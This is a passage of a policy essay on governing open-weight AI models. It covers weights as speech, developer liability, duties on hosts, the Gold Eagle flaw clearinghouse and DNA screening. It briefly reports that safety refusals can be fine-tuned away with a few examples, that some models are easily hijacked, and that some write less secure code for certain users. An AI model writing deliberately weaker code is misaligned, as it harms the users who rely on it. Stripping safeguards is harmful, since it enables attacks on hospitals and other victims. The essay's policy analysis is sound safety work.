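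The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption programs as weapons and required an export licence to publish their code online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, partly because officials had so much discretion. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

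Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech, because nobody writes them or can read them as an argument, and they are mainly functional. Researchers do learn from them, though, so a court might still give them some protection. It would probably be more lenient towards a rule aimed at what a model does, such as breaking into computers, than towards one aimed at the information it gives out. If so, a licence based on hacking ability would be easier to defend in court than one based on knowledge of pathogens, although pathogens are the more serious danger.

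Vagle's advice to build the protections in anyway is practical because they are not very burdensome. The Supreme Court set out the standard ones in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The licensing body has to decide within a short fixed time, a court has to review a refusal quickly, and the government has to go to court and prove its case. The Senate negotiators' plan, as reported in September, meets these requirements only partly, because the company would have to bring the challenge.

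A deadline and a quick hearing would also address some of the worry about pace. The burden of proof is a harder problem, because a government that had to prove in open court that a model could help build a weapon might have to disclose how. Judges would therefore need to see some of the evidence in private. The usual remedy for a mistaken release of information is to punish the speaker afterward, but that doesn't retrieve the copies, so a judge who lifts a block too early makes the same irreversible decision as a developer who publishes too early.

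## Liability, duties on hosts and investment in defence

Once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, a government can no longer control who gets them. It can still decide who pays for any resulting harm, set duties for companies that host or run models, and help likely victims protect themselves. If these measures worked well enough, it could accept open release of some models it would otherwise want to restrict.

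### Who pays for the harm

Suppose someone uses an altered open-weight model to attack a hospital. The attacker is most obviously at fault, but police may never find them, and they may have no money. The person who trained away the model's refusals may be an anonymous hobbyist. The site that distributed the altered copy could have removed it. The developer chose to publish the original, and is often the only party a victim can find and collect damages from.

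The main argument for making developers liable is that they would take more care. In Commey's model, a private developer weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears, and liability raises that share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights would earn its developer $30 million and cause $200 million of expected harm to others. A developer that bears 5% of the harm expects to pay $10 million, so it publishes. If it bears 20%, it expects to pay $40 million and would lose money by publishing, so it has to make the model safer or keep the weights private.

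Around the end of September 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. A Tech Policy Press article on federal risk reviews argues that even ordinary use of open models carries foreseeable risks, and that developers should have a duty to reduce them whether or not they publish the weights.

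But a developer that gives a model away collects only a small part of the benefit. If the model in the example were also worth $250 million to hospitals, researchers and other users, publishing it would do more good than harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would still withhold the model, because its own profit is only $30 million. Full liability could therefore prevent some releases that the public should want.

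Opponents also object that no one can insure against unknown users. An insurer that covers a hosted model can ask who the customers are, require monitoring, and raise the premium after an incident. If the weights are published, the insurer doesn't know how many people have copies, and people can still use those copies to cause harm after it cancels the policy. One model could also contribute to thousands of attacks at once, and insurers dislike covering losses that occur at the same time.

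The objection is too strong, since carmakers sell to strangers and still get insurance. They can get it partly because insurers have long records of car accidents, and no such records exist for open-weight models. A cap on damages would help, as would limiting liability to careless developers, such as those that never tested a model with its refusals removed. Either rule would leave some victims without compensation.

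Liability would also be hard to prove, because a victim may never learn which model an attacker ran in private. The developer can also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a different model. Victims would struggle to collect damages awarded by an American court from a Chinese company with no American assets, so the cost would fall mainly on American developers, even though the best open-weight models are Chinese.

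### A European liability law and an American safe harbour

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier provides it outside commercial activity. Gomes lists the directive as a way to hold companies accountable for the altered models they deploy.

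A safe harbour protects a company from legal claims if it meets certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes one for AI developers, but it would protect them from antitrust law, not from claims over misuse. Leading American developers want permission to cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

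Suppose an American company publishes a model, and a hobbyist in Lyon trains away its refusals and posts the altered copy for free. A criminal uses that copy to shut down a French clinic's computers, and a patient is injured because treatment comes too late.

Under the European directive, the patient could seek compensation but the clinic could not, because only individuals can claim. The hobbyist, who gave the copy away without any business purpose, would probably be exempt. The developer might also claim the exemption, though a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers is arguably engaged in commercial activity. The developer would also argue that the danger came from a later change it didn't control. The patient could answer that the developer knew how easily people remove refusals. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that this can take a few dozen training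 examples and a few minutes. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

The patient's case would be stronger if a company had altered the model and sold it, because the directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market as its manufacturer. Removing refusals takes too little computing power to make anyone a provider under the EU's AI Act, but a change's effect on risk also matters under the directive. The two laws could therefore treat the same alteration differently. The directive generally suits accidents better than crimes. For example, if a company put an altered model into a health app and the app recommended a dangerous dose, the victim would know whom to sue and on what grounds.

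The Manhattan Institute's proposal would apply before the attack. If independent evaluators tested the model with its refusals removed and found it dangerous, the developer wouldn't publish it. If the model passed, the developer would publish it and could cooperate with its rivals under protection from antitrust law. The patient could still sue the developer, because that protection doesn't affect injury claims. A government could adopt both policies, since one compensates victims and the other encourages safer releases.

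A safe harbour from misuse claims would be more controversial. For example, a law could protect any developer that tested its model properly and published the results. That would make the developer's costs easier to predict and insure, but the patient could then sue only the hobbyist and the criminal.

### What hosts and cloud providers can do

Several kinds of company stand between a published model and the people who use it, and each sees something different:

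| Company | What it can usually see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Site that distributes weights, such as Hugging Face | The files, their description and the uploader's account | Remove the model or close the account |
| Company that runs the model for customers | Requests, answers and customers' accounts | Filter requests or cut off a customer |
| Cloud company that rents out processors | Who is paying and how much computing they use | End the rental |

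People can run small models on their own computers without a company that hosts the model or rents them processors. Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see what they do. Most people can use a model the size of Kimi K3 only through a hosting or rental company. Duties on these companies would therefore do most to control the largest models and very little to control small ones.

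Distribution sites have too much material to examine closely. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and many of its users were uploading altered versions of existing ones. A site can automatically recognise an exact copy of a file it has removed, but a tiny change to the weights makes the file look new. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have been available for download, which suggests that sites don't treat missing refusals alone as a reason to remove a model. The sites don't seem to publish how many dangerous models they take down.

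Companies that fine-tune models for customers are in a better position, because they can inspect the training data and test the altered model before handing it over. They have reason to do so even for closed models. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

Attackers can also conceal their identity by using someone else's account. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November of automated attacks that used either cheap open models or illegal resellers of hosted access. A provider that checks only the name on an account may not detect an attacker who gets access through a reseller.

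Gomes would extend oversight to private copies by building it into chips. The chips would record large training runs, let inspectors verify what had been run, and limit unregistered jobs. This could help with the largest models, but the chips people already own lack these features, and small models can run on a laptop. It would also weaken the privacy that leads many people to choose open weights, and Gomes acknowledges the problem of protecting civil liberties.

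Narrower duties are more practical. A government could require distribution sites to respond to credible reports of a dangerous model, and cloud companies to verify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. The wording matters because many proposals assume that one company makes a product and controls everything that happens to it afterwards, as Slater (2026) points out in *Supporting Openness & Safety*. Open-source developers persuaded California's legislators to change several drafts for this reason, and Slater thinks the changes preserved the bills' safety aims. But persuading legislators takes legal and technical expertise that many open-source projects lack.

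### Planning for dangerous open models

Some people think governments should plan for dangerous open-weight models to be released regardless of policy. They point out that open models are only months behind hosted ones, that no government controls every developer, and that a single release makes a capability available worldwide. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that foreign models will remain available even if the US government restricts American developers.

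This is a strong argument for spending on defence but a weaker one against restrictions. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year still has reason to prevent one this year, if defenders will use the extra time to prepare. The argument also depends on defenders being able to prepare, which is much easier for software than for engineered viruses.

Many of the preparations needed against hacking are ordinary maintenance. The attacks the NCSC described exploited known weaknesses with common tools, but attackers could now work faster, more persistently and at low cost. An organisation that already installs updates promptly and knows which of its systems are exposed to the internet is therefore well prepared, but many do neither.

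### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, the US government's clearing house for software flaws, is meant to speed up this maintenance. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, in the same executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. The Treasury manages it with help from the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It works roughly as follows:

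1. Companies and researchers report flaws that AI tools have found, through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
2. Software checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps to rank the flaws by urgency.
3. The clearing house sends the results to the software's makers and to organisations that use it, such as banks and power companies.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse also tries to keep participants from searching the same code twice. A White House official said the programme would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The programme therefore doesn't depend on open weights, but it could reduce the harm from publishing them.

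Participation is voluntary. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes Shane Barney, a former government security chief, who worries that companies don't know what legal protection they will get if they report a flaw that has no fix yet. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) warned in early September that this law would expire at the end of the month unless Congress renewed it.

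The clearing house may also be too slow. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team lacks the money for enough analysts (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months. The security company Mandiant found in March that patches were already arriving an average of seven days after working attacks. Moussouris also warns that a central store of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for hackers.

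Other experts quoted by Cybersecurity Dive disagree about whether the government needs a new body. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, thinks the private sector is already doing the work well and would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard thinks the government can usefully tell people about flaws and what to do about them. This seems the most promising part of the programme, because a small town's water company may have no other way to learn which repair is urgent. But a central ranking can't be right for everyone, because a hospital and a bank may need to install the same repairs in a different order, as Moussouris points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*.

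### Whether more flaws are getting fixed

The government has published no figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped fix. Moussouris urged it to measure repair rates before and after the launch, since otherwise nobody will know whether the programme worked.

The best available numbers come from Anthropic's separate programme. By late May, maintainers had patched 97 (about 6%) of the nearly 1,600 flaws the company had reported in open-source projects. By November 2, Anthropic knew of patches for about 12% of its reported flaws, but the number without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. AI was finding flaws much faster than people were fixing them. Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check reports and to design and distribute repairs.

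These figures call for some caution. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the May data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many of the company's reports turned out to be duplicates. Attackers also may not be able to find or use every unpatched flaw.

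If too few people are available to fix software flaws, paying more people to do so may help more than finding further flaws. Moussouris wants governments to fund open-source maintainers, and to require companies that sell closed software to spend part of their profit on the open-source code they use. She also suggests making commercial software companies liable for flaws in their products. That rule would apply whichever model an attacker used. In the French clinic example, the patient might find it easier to sue the company that sold the clinic insecure software than to trace the altered model.

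### Screening DNA orders

The closest equivalent in biology is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Before making a sequence, the supplier compares it with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. The Wilson Center counts screening among the practical barriers to misuse, along with access to a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill. A model's text doesn't remove these barriers, although a good model might help someone plan how to get past them.

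The screening requirement in America's AI Action Plan covers only federally funded research institutions. Terrorists usually work outside these institutions, so the rule would affect them only indirectly, by giving suppliers that want to sell to universities a reason to screen. An attacker could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

Even suppliers that screen orders have to be reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier catches 80% of dangerous orders and an attacker tries four of them. If their mistakes are independent and they don't warn each other, the chance that all four refuse is only 41% (0.8⁴). If each catches 95%, the chance is 81%. Sharing warnings about refused customers could raise it further, because the attacker might get only one real attempt.

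There is no good public record of how many dangerous DNA orders screening has stopped. A low number would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few people tried, that screening deterred people from trying, or that it missed their orders. The main argument for screening is that it costs little compared with a pandemic. It does little to stop someone who can make the DNA themselves or already has the pathogen.

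### Public support for American open models

Governments can also support safer open-weight models at home. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make this a national priority because most of the capable open models are now Chinese. In September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

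Honest users might suffer fewer accidents and break-ins if they switched from Chinese models to better American ones. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards or to hijack into following an outsider's instructions. It adds that several Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others.

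A skilled attacker can choose any model and remove its refusals, so a safer American model gives them no reason to stop using a Chinese one. Publishing the American model would increase the danger if it were better at hacking than anything else people could download. The policy might do more to discourage opportunistic attackers, who tend to use whatever is popular and easy to find. They would meet more refusals if the most popular model were cautious, though copies with the refusals removed would soon be available.

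Support of this kind would therefore mostly change whose models people use. That may still be worth paying for, since it would make American businesses less dependent on companies that answer to the Chinese government. The Manhattan Institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular, which makes them hard to plan around. A reliable schedule might attract these developers, but the Chinese models are also cheaper, and publicity about their risks won't change that.

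The government could limit its funding to developers that filter dangerous biology out of their training data and test their models with hostile fine-tuning. It could also pay for open models that specialise in repairing software. Volunteers who maintain open-source code have the longest backlog of flaws to fix, and they could run such a model without waiting for a company to select them.
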